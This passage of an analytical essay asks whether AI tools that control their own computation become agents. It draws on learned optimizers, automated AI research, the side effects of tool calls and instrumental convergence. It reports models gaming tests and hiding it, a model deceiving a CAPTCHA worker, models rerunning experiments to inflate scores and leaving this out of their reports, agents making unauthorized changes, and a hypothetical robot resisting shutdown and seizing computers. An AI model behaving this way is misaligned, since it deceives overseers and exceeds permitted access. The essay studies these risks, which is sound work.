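The case on the other side rests largely on incidents. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AIs "tend to get more driven" as developers train them to be more effective. It offers these examples:

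- OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests.
- Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes cheated at programming by returning the values that a test expected instead of solving the general problem, and sometimes altered the tests. Users reported that it also hid the cheating.
- An OpenAI model persuaded a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep machines out of websites, by saying that it had a vision impairment.

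Nobody asked for these actions, so they are evidence that models can take unwelcome initiative. They are weaker evidence that reasoning training is responsible. The model in the CAPTCHA case was GPT-4, which OpenAI released before it had any reasoning models, and it reasoned aloud because testers told it to. The supplement gives a more direct explanation for Claude's cheating, which is that training rewards a model for passing tests and so also rewards any cheating that goes undetected. Graves's networks, which were hardly agents, exploited a loophole in their penalty for much the same reason.

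None of these incidents includes a comparison of the same model before and after reasoning training. A fair comparison would require training one of two copies of a model to reason without tools, then giving both copies the same open-ended task, the same permissions, and plenty of opportunities to exceed their instructions.

### Agents by design

The supplement also gives a simpler reason for the spread of agents. Companies are trying to build them because users want them and investors are excited about them. In January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that agents might "join the workforce" that year, and Microsoft and Google promoted agents at their developer conferences.

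When OpenAI announced two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, in 2025, it was equally open that it had trained them to reason about when and how to use tools, including a programming environment. It called the result a step toward "a more agentic ChatGPT" that can carry out tasks for its users. Since OpenAI trained the models to use tools, their tool use is not an unexpected tendency.

Deliberate design is therefore a serious alternative to the causal claim. It is less of a problem for premise 4, which doesn't require agency to appear by accident and predicts that companies will build agent-like machinery because it outperforms the alternative. Gwern's argument would be right if companies gave question-answerers more freedom because it improved the answers. But if customers simply wanted tools that could book flights and fix software, agents would have spread however models managed their computation.

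OpenAI's announcement suggests that both reasons applied. In it, OpenAI promises a system that can work independently, but also reports that combining reasoning with tools led to significantly stronger results on academic benchmarks, which score only the answer. A model that can run a calculation has an advantage over one that has to do the arithmetic in text. This is fairly good evidence that developers will give tools to a competitive question-answering model. It is weaker evidence that the model's control over its own reasoning contributed to that decision, because a model with a fixed token budget would also benefit from a calculator.

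Control over computation and the ability to act as an agent may also have a common cause. The technology news site The Decoder reports that, according to OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek, the reinforcement learning system that trained the company's 2025 mathematics olympiad model also helped train ChatGPT Agent. It also helped train a model that came second in a programming contest after writing code for nearly ten hours. A training method that rewards results over a long series of steps works for both lines of a proof and clicks on a website.

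In that case, a company that has trained a good reasoner already has much of what it needs to train an agent. Control over computation might then help agents spread by making them cheaper to build, though the company would still have to decide whether to build one. I find this causal claim much easier to believe than the stronger one that agency creeps in.

### The October 2026 mathematics manuscripts

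The best evidence that a model can manage a very large computation and remain a tool comes from mathematics. According to OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, the company's model took the 2025 olympiad test in two sessions of four and a half hours, with no tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. It solved five of the six problems, enough for a gold medal. Wei attributed this to general-purpose reinforcement learning and more computation at the time of answering, not to methods specific to mathematics.

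A much larger set of results appeared in October 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which fall into 372 families of results. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly one in eleven. Nearly every manuscript came from one prompt to one AI agent, and the average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing.

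*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates that each result took 1 to 20 million tokens and cost $100 to $1,000, far too little for the swarms of 10,000 agents used in earlier work. OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. About 42% come with a complete proof that a computer can check. The company withdrew three proofs and repaired fourteen others. Most of the results are general proofs, and only about a fifth are counterexamples, which a program might find by trying many cases.

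The system was working as a tool by Karnofsky's definition, although OpenAI called it an agent. People chose the problems, the model returned a manuscript for each one it could make progress on, and people decided what to do with the manuscripts. The model also did original research, which Yudkowsky said in 2012 a sufficiently powerful planning tool would have to do. Over millions of tokens, it presumably had to choose approaches, abandon the ones that failed and decide when a proof was finished. It had about as much control over its computation as anyone in the original debate imagined, but its output was still a paper for someone to read.

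This is a strong case against the claim that such control must turn a tool into an agent. I think it is weaker evidence of how the same model would behave elsewhere, because a request for a proof gives a model little reason to do anything except prove the theorem. OpenAI also published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results, so outsiders know very little about how it divided its time on the rest. The olympiad test is cleaner in one respect, because its rules excluded any outside action.

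Mathematics also suits tools unusually well, because a mathematician can in principle settle a question by thought alone. A system that only reasons therefore gives up relatively little. But a chemist often can't predict a reaction without running it, and a programmer needs to know what happens when the code runs on real data. In those fields, a model that can act gets information it couldn't get from any amount of internal computation, so its developer has a reason to connect it to a laboratory or a server even if customers only want answers.

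## Learned optimizers, architecture search and control over training

OpenAI's mathematics model had a lot of control over how it worked on each theorem, but none over its training. Some of the actions on Gwern's list happen before a system answers anything, such as deciding how far to adjust each weight after an error or how many layers a network should have. Engineers usually make these choices by hand. If machines make them better, premise 2 applies to building a system as well as to running it.

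### A network that trains other networks

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its *loss*, a measure of its error. The *gradient* gives the rate at which the loss changes as each weight changes, and the simplest training method moves every weight a little way against it:

new weight = old weight − *α* × gradient

Suppose a network has a single weight, set to 1, and its loss is the square of that weight. The gradient is 2, so a step size *α* of 0.5 moves the weight straight to its best value, 0. If the loss is ten times the square, the gradient is 20, and the same *α* moves the weight to −9, much farther from 0 than it started. An *α* of 0.05 would have reached 0. In a real network, the best step also differs between weights and changes during training. Adam, an optimizer from 2014, uses a formula written by people to adapt each weight's step from running averages of past gradients.

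A *learned optimizer* replaces the formula with a small neural network. Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*, built one that works like this:

1. For each weight of the network in training, the optimizer takes in the gradient and its own memory of earlier gradients.
2. It outputs a change to that weight. One small network, with two layers of 20 units, handles every weight, but keeps a separate memory for each.
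3. After a number of such steps, the researchers add up the losses along the way.
4. They adjust the optimizer's own weights to reduce this total, and repeat the process on another problem.

In symbols, if *φ* stands for the optimizer's weights, step 4 reduces:

*L*(*φ*) = E[ Σ*ₜ* *f*(*θₜ*) ]

Here *f* is the loss of the network being trained, *θₜ* is that network's weights after *t* steps, and the average is over practice problems. The researchers trained the learned optimizer with Adam, a hand-designed optimizer.

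On a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, the learned optimizer clearly beat Adam and the other standard methods. It kept its lead when the network had twice as many hidden units or a second hidden layer, but it no longer worked well when the units applied a different function to their inputs.

Google's remedy was far more training. In *VeLO*, Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) trained an optimizer on a very wide variety of small problems, using the equivalent of about 4,000 months of computing on one of Google's TPU chips. Without any tuning, it beat Adam with a tuned step size on all 83 similar problems they tested. On about half of them, Adam needed more than four times as many steps to reach the same loss.

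VeLO's updates also account for the rest of the training run, in a limited way. The user gives it the total number of training steps, and its own training rewarded only a low loss at the end of a run. It learned to vary the size of its updates over the run, and the loss often drops sharply just before the end. It may even let the loss rise temporarily. This is control in Demski's sense, since each update determines where the next one starts.

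The learned optimizer VeLO's own training didn't carry over to large problems. VeLO fell behind on networks with more than about 500 million parameters and on runs approaching 200,000 steps. On an 8-billion-parameter language model, it was unstable and did worse than an untuned standard optimizer. When VeLO took over a run that another optimizer had started, the loss jumped immediately.

Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023), in *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, independently tested VeLO on four larger problems against five hand-designed optimizers at their default settings. VeLO reached the lowest training loss on only one problem. On ImageNet, a large photograph dataset, its loss was more than twice Adam's. The claim that VeLO needs no tuning is also doubtful, because its performance depends heavily on the number of steps the user enters. On one problem VeLO reached the target in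 time only with the lower of two settings, and on another only with the higher.

Later progress came partly from giving the optimizer less to control. *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) describes an optimizer that was trained for 4.5 GPU-hours on four tiny image problems. It chooses the direction in which to move the weights, while the user sets the overall step size. An earlier version had also learned a schedule for the step size, and failed on large problems. Celo2 trained a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, a million times larger than anything used in its own training, and did better than a well-tuned AdamW, the variant of Adam that most language models use. Human design contributed to this result, since Celo2 includes a step taken from Muon, a hand-designed optimizer from 2024.

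Bao, the database planner, also learned well only when choosing from a short list of options. A controller with more options needs more experience to learn to use them, and that experience may not resemble the problems it handles later.

Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, trained an optimizer with the Celo2 design to imitate Muon at first, then gradually let it diverge from Muon. It beat Muon on language models with 30 and 124 million parameters but did worse than Muon at 1.3 billion. Leading language models are hundreds of times larger still, so the result at 1.3 billion matters most to a company choosing an optimizer.

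### Learning how to learn

A learned optimizer changes another network's weights. In *meta-reinforcement learning*, a network learns a learning procedure and then carries it out itself, without any change to its weights.

The network plays many short tasks with different hidden rules. At every step it receives its last action and the resulting reward, and it carries its internal state forward. Ordinary reinforcement learning slowly adjusts the weights over all the tasks. Since the rules keep changing, the network has to use its internal state to work out the rules of the current task, because memorizing good actions doesn't work well. The researchers then freeze the weights, and the network still gets better at each new task as it plays.

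*Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) tested a trained network on eleven slot machines. One of the first ten paid 5 and the others paid about 1. The eleventh paid less than any of them, but the amount revealed which machine paid 5. The network pulled the eleventh machine first and then went to the one it had revealed. It gave up some reward for information that improved its later decisions, as Howard's theory of the value of information recommends, though nobody had programmed it to calculate that value. A standard bandit rule, which judges each machine by what it pays, would soon have stopped choosing the eleventh.

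Unlike any learned optimizer, this network controls part of its own learning after its developers have finished training it. But that control lasts only as long as the task, and the network has learned to explore only the kind of task it was trained on.

*Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for a general learning rule that any agent could use. A reinforcement learning rule determines how an agent updates its choice of actions and its predictions. People normally decide what the agent should predict, such as its total future reward. Here, some of the agent's outputs had no assigned meaning, and a second network served as the rule by setting targets for all the agent's outputs. The researchers ran a population of agents in many environments and adjusted the rule so that agents following it earned more reward.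 Some of the outputs with no assigned meaning came to carry information about events in the near future, such as large rewards.

A version called Disco57, developed on 57 Atari games, outperformed the hand-designed rules on those games. According to a reader's *Paper Notes* (2026), it scored 13.86, averaged over the middle half of its results, on a scale where a human player scores 1. The rule also worked on other benchmarks, including the dungeon game NetHack, which is better evidence than the Atari score because the Atari games had shaped the rule. A version developed on a wider range of environments performed even better.

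This success is consistent with VeLO's failures. Atari agents are small enough that the researchers could run large numbers of them, while nobody can run thousands of full-sized language models for practice.

### Searching for a network design

*Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Zoph and Le, 2016) describes a network trained to design other networks. This controller writes out a design one choice at a time, such as the number of filters in a layer or which earlier layers feed into it. A program builds and trains each network, and the network's accuracy on images kept out of training determines the controller's reward. Reinforcement learning then makes the choices in accurate designs more likely. After 12,800 designs, on 800 GPUs, the search had produced a network with a 3.65% error rate on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, compared with 3.74% for the best comparable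 human design.

A search on this scale might succeed by trying so many designs, even if the controller learned nothing. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, tested this by choosing designs at random from the options that leading search methods used. Random search that dropped poor candidates early did at least as well as ENAS, a much faster descendant of Zoph and Le's method, on both images and text. When the candidates shared weights, so that each didn't need training from scratch, random search set a record for automated design on the text benchmark and came close to the best result on images.

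Much of the gain therefore came from the list of options, which people had written so that most combinations would work fairly well. Choosing between them added little, so this is weak support for premise 2. Random search would almost never succeed in a less carefully designed space, such as the space of all possible computer programs, where hardly any train a network at all.

### Chollet's forecast

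Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* quotes a January 2019 prediction by François Chollet, the creator of the programming library Keras. Chollet suspected that in less than ten years, automated search would entirely supersede the tricks for training and designing networks that researchers had published between 2015 and 2019.

With two years left, this looks unlikely for optimizers. *Adam symmetry theorem* (2025) examines the 28 highest-scoring language models on one index and finds that every main training optimizer developers have disclosed is a variant of Adam, AdamW or Muon, all of which people designed. AdamW dates from 2017, so it is one of the tricks Chollet had in mind, and it is now losing ground to Muon, another human invention. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* calls Muon AdamW's first serious challenger in nearly a decade and lists DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5 among the models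 that use it. The transformer, the attention-based design that nearly all leading language models still build on, also dates from 2017.

Many companies don't disclose their optimizers, so the evidence is incomplete. Chollet could also turn out to be right if language models do the searching by reading papers and rewriting training code, an approach that looked far-fetched in 2019.

### Language models that rewrite training code

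AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, combines a language model with an older kind of search. The model proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores the result, and the system keeps promising programs as starting points for further changes. According to DeepMind, AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide up a matrix calculation used in training Google's Gemini models, which made the calculation 23% faster and cut total training time by 1%. Because AlphaEvolve itself runs on Gemini, this slightly sped up the development of its own successors. *Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs* reports that AlphaEvolve later found new learning rules for games with hidden information, and that these outperformed the best existing rules.

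Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, built a simpler system called autoresearch, in which agents repeatedly edit training code and keep the changes that help. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* gives examples of edits that worked, including new constants for AdamW, an extra multiplier in the attention calculation, and a different random seed. The new seed can only have helped by luck. Karpathy considered the improvements real but not groundbreaking.

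In a harder test, the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published and the models had never seen (Owen and Bye, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, 2026). The published method, from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), addresses a weakness of ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a model learns only whether an attempt succeeded. It turns the model into its own teacher by using the more detailed feedback that is often available, such as an error message that explains what went wrong.

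GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours for experiments and no internet access. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, apparently by reusing earlier techniques. But its method slowed training, and with equal running time it achieved 15%. Fable 5's method produced no improvement.

Both models also used computation to make their results look better. They repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored well by chance, and both acknowledged in their transcripts that this would inflate the score. Fable 5 wrote that its repeats were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It barely mentioned them in its final write-up, and Sol left its own out. As with Graves's networks, the computation did more to improve the score than to achieve the purpose behind it, but these models could describe what they were doing.

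Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had already learned the human method from their training data but still failed to match it. Fable 5.1 gave up on the method after several disappointing experiments.

### When agents beat the researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study by Anthropic and its collaborators, had a very different outcome. Teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents tried to fix one fault at a time in a small language model. The ten faults included deception and sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user's mistaken belief.

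An agent reads a survey of earlier research and the results of the other agents, proposes a training method, and writes the code. A separate program then tests the retrained model on three to five benchmarks whose contents the agent can't see. For each benchmark, the program calculates the fraction of the gap between the original score and a perfect score that the method closes. It combines these fractions using a geometric mean, so a method that closes 40% of the gap on two benchmarks but none of it on a third scores zero.

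The agents found methods that worked for all ten faults, including on a benchmark nobody had told them about. Twenty-eight people with experience in AI safety also contributed ideas for seven of the faults. For all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Starting the agents with a human idea made no difference.

The comparison favored the agents, because their figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, while each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea and never saw how it performed. Chen and colleagues say they don't regard it as a direct comparison. The agents also weren't especially inventive. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods were versions of one known approach.

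Feedback probably explains most of the difference between the two studies. Chen's agents got a score after about half an hour of training on one GPU, and they only had to improve on a model with an obvious fault. Epoch's models had to beat a strong existing method, and their experiments took far more computing. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* makes the same distinction between tasks where success is easy to verify and research in general. Choosing the next experiment well also matters less when tests are short, because a mistake wastes only half an hour. So Chen's study is good evidence that agents can improve training, but weaker evidence that they are good at the metalevel part of research.

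These results may soon be out of date. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people tried to speed up a training script with the help of an AI model. Those with Fable 5 made as much progress in about 4.4 hours as those with the older Opus 4.6 made in eight.

### Changing oneself and designing a successor

A system might alter its own training or design another system. People often call both self-improvement, but the two give humans different opportunities for control.

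Andrychowicz and colleagues mention networks from the early 1990s that could modify their own weights. Such a network changes while it is running, so the system that people tested may not be the one they are using an hour later. The design was very general, but it made good learning rules hard to find, and the successful methods since then have mostly kept the trainer and the trainee apart:

| System | What it changes | Does it change itself? |
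|---|---|---|
| VeLO and Celo2 | The weights of another network | No |
| Wang and colleagues' network | Its internal state | Yes, for the length of a task |
| Zoph and Le's controller | The design of another network | No, a separate training process updates it |
| AlphaEvolve | Code, including some that trains later Gemini models | Only through its successors |
| Chen and colleagues' agents | The weights of another model | No |

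Chen and colleagues also had a model train a more capable successor, the arrangement that people worry about most. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full training. Sonnet 5 could create data but not new training methods, and an audit rejected any solution that made one of the ten faults significantly worse.

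This is close to the limited self-improvement that Karnofsky proposed in 2012. People can examine the successor before anyone uses it, and they can reject it.

Zoph and Le's controller chose every layer of its best image classifier, but the classifier contains no part of the controller. It would still label pictures without the controller, and it has no more control over its own computation than if a person had designed it. The same is true of a network that VeLO trained. Gwern counts these choices as ways for a network to be more of an agent, but the agency here belongs to the development process. Competition could lead companies to use many agents in development while their products remained ordinary tools. On this evidence, premise 4 is much more convincing as a claim about how companies will build AI systems than as a claim about what the systems contain.

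General-purpose language models weaken this defense because the same model can be both the developer and the product. Anthropic sells Claude Opus 4.8 to customers, and Chen and colleagues used it as a researcher. A company that wants a model to run experiments and improve training code has to give it those skills. Zoph and Le's controller was separate from the networks it designed, but a general-purpose model still has these skills when a customer asks it an ordinary question.

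Examining the successor also works only if people can recognize its faults. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated research could produce a convincing case that the next model is safe, but with errors that neither people nor agents notice. They argue that this could happen even if the agents doing the research weren't trying to sabotage it. Chen's agents worked on faults that already had benchmarks. If the model writing the training data has a fault that nobody has thought to measure, it could pass that fault on to a successor that only answers questions.

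## When computation has effects outside the system

Karnofsky's definition of a tool assumes that a system can finish computing before it affects the world. His tool worked from a fixed data set, and nothing left the machine before the answer. Today's reasoning models look things up, run programs and save notes while they are still working, so they may change things outside the system before anyone reads the answer.

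### Pure functions and side effects

In programming, a *pure function* returns a result that depends only on its inputs, and it changes nothing else. A function that adds up the lengths of the roads on a route is pure. If it also saves the route to the user's history, it has a *side effect*, which is a change outside the process running the computation, other than the answer it returns. A program can run a pure function a thousand times, or stop it halfway, and use only time and electricity. A search built entirely from pure functions can therefore evaluate terrible plans without harming anyone.

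The rules of the web use a looser standard than purity. thoughtbot's *HTTP Safety Doesn't Happen by Accident* quotes an older version of the HTTP standard, which defines a request as "safe" if the sender neither asks for nor expects any change on the server. Ordinary requests to view a page are safe in this sense, but they aren't necessarily pure, because the server may still change something, if only by adding a line to its log. The standard doesn't hold the sender accountable for such changes.

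### Grading the steps

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, distinguish the text in a model's context from the changes the model has made to the world. Deleting text always undoes a thought. Changes to the world may be exactly reversible, like creating a file, or impossible to reverse, like a settled payment. Other changes fall in between because someone can only make up for them, such as by sending a correction after a mistaken email.

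Exact reversal is harder than it sounds. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for it. There must be a full record of the earlier state, the system must be able to restore that state without anybody's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed version. By these standards, the usual steps in a reasoning model's work look like this:

| Step | What changes | Who can see it | Can anyone undo it? |
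|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a thought | The model's context | The operator, and the user if the product shows it | Yes, by deleting the text |
| Running code in an isolated process | Temporary files | The operator | Yes, by discarding the process |
| Reading a stored file | At most an access log | Whoever keeps the log | There is little to undo |
| Writing to memory that later sessions read | What the model knows next time | Later sessions and their users | Yes, but not what those sessions have already done with it |
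| Fetching a web page | The site's log, and sometimes more | The site's operator | No, because the site already has the request |
| Starting further copies of the model | The computing in use, plus whatever the copies do | The operator | Someone can stop the copies, but not recover the computing |
| Calling a service that changes records | The records, and anything they trigger | Everyone who uses the records | Sometimes |

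Fetching a web page is the most disputed case. Zhai and colleagues treat it like reading a file, as a step that changes nothing. But OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out that opening a page sends the site the requested address, which sites commonly log. The address may contain search terms or other details from the user's question. On a badly designed site, opening a link may cancel a booking. Waghmare and Sufi's software normally treats a fetch as read-only, but moves it to the most serious of its five classes once the session has read data, unless the destination is on an approved list.

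An agent's memory affects its later tasks. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026), which tests agents on business software, some agents could save written procedures for use in later tasks. This raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate from 72.7% to 76.1% and cut the average cost per task from $0.56 to $0.38, so developers have a good reason to allow it. But the paper recommends treating the saved procedures as untrusted input, because a mistake in one session can carry over into the next.

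Undoing a step can also cause damage. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring a file from a saved copy brought back the original text exactly, but erased changes that someone else had made in the meantime. *Planarian* (2026) adds that recovery has to cover both the local machine and any remote services, and keep them consistent with the model's context. Otherwise the model might keep working from a record that no longer exists.

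### One question, from first thought to answer

Suppose a city engineer asks a reasoning model how much longer journeys would take if an old bridge closed for repairs.

1. The model writes a plan, which is to estimate the bridge's traffic and then test some detours.
2. It reads last year's traffic counts from the city's files.
3. It writes a small simulation and runs it in an isolated process, which the system then deletes.
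4. It searches the web for the bridge by name, and opens a contractor's report on an earlier closure.
5. It starts three copies of itself to test three detours at once.
6. It saves a note that one traffic sensor gives unreliable counts.
7. It files a repair request for the sensor with the city's maintenance service.
8. It reports a delay of twelve minutes, and the engineer decides whether to close the bridge.

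The repair request is an action by any ordinary standard. A technician may drive out because of it, and the engineer never asked for it. Where thinking first becomes acting depends on what the city is worried about. If the closure is confidential, the first action is the web search, because the search company now has a record of someone's interest in that bridge. If the city cares about the quality of later work, the first action is the note, which may lead another engineer's session to ignore the sensor next month. Yet the model could have chosen all the steps up to the note because each seemed likely to improve an answer.

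Real research runs consist mostly of milder steps, such as reading. In *IdeaTrail* (2026), which records agents developing scientific ideas, 87.7% of tool calls read or retrieved something and 9.5% wrote or edited text. But 36.5% of all calls were web searches or page retrievals, so the agents routinely contacted outside servers.

Coding agents are harder to grade. According to *TraceLab* (2026), they use the tool that runs commands most, followed by tools for reading and editing files. A command can do anything from listing a folder to deleting it, so you can't tell from the tool's name how serious a step is.

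### Effects that need no tool

Even a model that only writes thoughts uses a processor that other people may be waiting for. Zhai and colleagues leave tokens and time out of their classes because they can't be recovered once used, which is reasonable for deciding what to undo. But one user's long computation can delay another's answer, so Du and colleagues cut the number of loops in busy periods. The effect on any one person is usually tiny, and the operator can limit it. It would matter more if a system tried to get extra computing for itself.

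The answer itself can have much larger effects, including on the thing it describes. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives the example of route planners, whose directions can change traffic enough to make driving worse, even if every recommendation is correct.

Suppose 4,000 drivers cross a city each morning by two routes. Each route has a bridge, which takes one minute for every 100 cars on it, and a highway, which always takes 45 minutes. The bridge comes first on the northern route and last on the southern route. With 2,000 drivers on each route, everyone needs 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

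A back street leads from the end of the northern bridge to the start of the southern one, and takes almost no time. A planner calculates from current traffic that a driver who uses both bridges will need only 20 + 20 = 40 minutes. This is true for one driver, but if all 4,000 get the same advice and follow it, each bridge takes 40 minutes and everyone needs 80.

A better planner would account for its own influence and correctly forecast 80 minutes. It would still recommend the back street, because a driver who returned to either highway while everyone else used both bridges would take 40 + 45 = 85 minutes. This is an example of *Braess's paradox*, in which an extra road makes every journey longer. Gwern notes that people regularly accuse Google Maps and Waze of causing it, especially in Los Angeles.

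How the planner uses its influence depends on how its designers score it. If they scored it on the city's average journey time, it would do best by recommending the back street to only 500 of the 4,000 drivers and splitting the rest evenly, for an average of just under 65 minutes. If they scored it only on the accuracy of its forecasts, it might recommend roads whose times are easy to predict, even slow ones. More generally, changing the world can make questions about it easier to answer, which Gwern lists among Bostrom's objections to question-answering AI. These planners only display routes, so restricting their tools would make no difference.

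### How often models make changes nobody asked for

*Terminal Agents Suffice* measured how often agents tried to change records during tasks that only asked for information. Agents with a general command line tried to on 9 of 465 tasks, and agents with a fixed list of tools tried to on 2 of 466. In the clearest case, the task was to read an access token for a news feed, but three of the four models tried to replace the token instead.

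The rate is much higher when the task does call for changes and the request is easy to misread. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 models 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2% of the 2,211 runs, the model made a change that the user hadn't authorized, and about half of these runs had effects visible outside the workspace. For example, a user asks the model to forward Alice's email about a plan, and the model picks one of two emails with the same subject without asking which the user meant. Models were instructed to ask about ambiguous requests like this, but they went ahead without asking 38.8% of the time. The overall rate of unauthorized changes ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. The researchers designed these tasks to elicit such mistakes, so the figures overstate how often they happen in ordinary use, and newer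 models have replaced most of those tested.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made in actual use. About 80% came from agents that seemed to have some safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% seemed to have a person involved. Only 0.8% of the calls appeared irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 calls. Claude made these classifications from limited context, and the 0.8% figure depends on what counts as irreversible.

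In Waghmare and Sufi's draft labels, 21.5% of 536 tools are in the most serious class. The two percentages are compatible because one is a share of tools and the other reflects how often agents used them.

Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, sorted 177,436 publicly available agent tools into those that read data, those that analyze it, and those that directly change something. Between November 2024 and February 2026, the last group's share of downloads rose from 27% to 65%. Downloads don't show how often agents called the tools, and many of the changes are as ordinary as editing a file. But Stein also mentions serious mistakes in which deployed agents deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records.

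### Whether anyone can state a rule against acting

If Gwern is right that no firm boundary separates an algorithm from its environment, nobody can state the rule against acting that is supposed to keep a tool from being an agent. If "acting" means changing anything outside the system, the rule forbids all computing, since every computation uses hardware. If it means changing something on purpose, the rule allows a web request that reveals a secret by accident, and enforcing the rule would require knowing the system's purposes.

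Waghmare and Sufi's work offers some support, because careful definitions didn't produce agreement. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the labels with an AI model's help, he kept 75 and moved 67 to a more serious class. Some of the differences came from assumptions about whether outsiders would see a change and who could reverse it.

The opposing view is that engineers don't need a definition of action. According to *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026), the model in most current agents only produces text, and a separate program, the runtime, reads that text and determines what to execute. The runtime also holds the permissions, keeps the logs, and can isolate the code it runs. An engineer can therefore replace "do not act" with "execute only the operations on this list", which is precise even if nobody can say which of those operations are actions.

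Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, documentation from the time of Claude 4.6, describes such a line in practice. The model may open only addresses that the user supplied or that appeared in earlier results. Customers can restrict it to certain sites, limit the number of fetches, or turn the tool off. These limits resemble the short list of approved ways to look things up that Karnofsky suggested in 2012. Anthropic warns that some risk of leaking data remains.

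How well such a line holds depends on where engineers enforce it. Developers can label a tool as read-only or destructive, but *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that these labels are advisory under their specification. A fixed list of tools is a stronger restriction, but it can still fail. On 12 tasks in *Terminal Agents Suffice*, agents with such a list reached data that none of their tools exposed, because their account had wider permissions than the tools did. The paper therefore recommends restricting the account itself, with read-only access for tasks that only retrieve information. It also recommends an isolated container, network access to a single service, and a log of every request. It didn't test this arrangement, but an account without write access would have blocked the unrequested changes on its information-only tasks.

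Restricting the tools instead of the account also hurt performance badly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 73% of tasks with a command line and 33% with the fixed list. Even on the types of task the list could handle, the model completed only 52% with the list, against 73% with the command line. If Premise 4 is right, developers will give up restrictions like this one. They have less reason to give up read-only access when a task requires no changes.

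Another possible safeguard is to have a person approve each step, but this becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. In *SCARVA* (2026), models averaged between 17.6 and 125.1 tool calls per software safety assessment. Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Logs scale better, but they only help people discover a disclosure after it has happened.

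*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* also predicts that training will weaken the boundary. As developers reward models for the results of long tasks that involve tools, the models learn which tool to use, what to remember and when to stop, which engineers used to program into the runtime. Permissions can stay outside the model, but a model trained this way may also learn to exploit gaps in them.

The engineers' view is stronger for everything that passes through the runtime. Gwern's point rules out a tool with no effects, but people can still choose which effects to allow, and a read-only account limits a system whether or not reading counts as acting. Premise 5 therefore depends partly on permissions. A system that manages its own research will affect things outside itself in the normal course of its work, and how far those effects go depends heavily on what its operators let it reach. Permissions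 can't limit the effects of its answers in the same way, because a tool is useful only if people act on what it tells them.

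## The pressure to acquire more compute and time

Permissions limit what a system can affect. According to the best-known version of premise 5, a capable system would have a reason to get around these limits, because more computing power and time help with almost any question. This is an *instrumental pressure*, a reason to seek something because it is useful for almost any goal.

### From a chess robot to a stolen server

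The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the argument at a 2008 conference, in a talk transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009). He used the example of a chess-playing robot because it sounds harmless. In a later version, *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013), the robot's only goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. It can't win games once it is unplugged, so it has a reason to stop anyone from unplugging it. More computing power would improve its play, so it also has a reason to break into other computers. Omohundro calls such tendencies "drives" and expects a system to act on them unless something explicitly contradicts them.

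Another of his drives is ordinary metareasoning. The robot would improve its search algorithms and divide its computing among its parts so that one more unit of computing would help each part equally. A program that can estimate how much one more unit would help already has most of what it needs to decide how much to pay for it.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called the general claim *instrumental convergence*. His list of things that help with almost any goal includes staying in operation, becoming more intelligent and acquiring resources. For a tool that plans its own search, the argument goes like this:

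1. The system looks for a plan that is likely to produce a good answer.
2. More computation makes a good answer more likely.
3. More processors and more time allow more computation.
4. An interruption would leave a worse answer, or none.
5. Some of the available plans include getting more processors or preventing an interruption.
6. Those plans score higher, unless something else counts against them.

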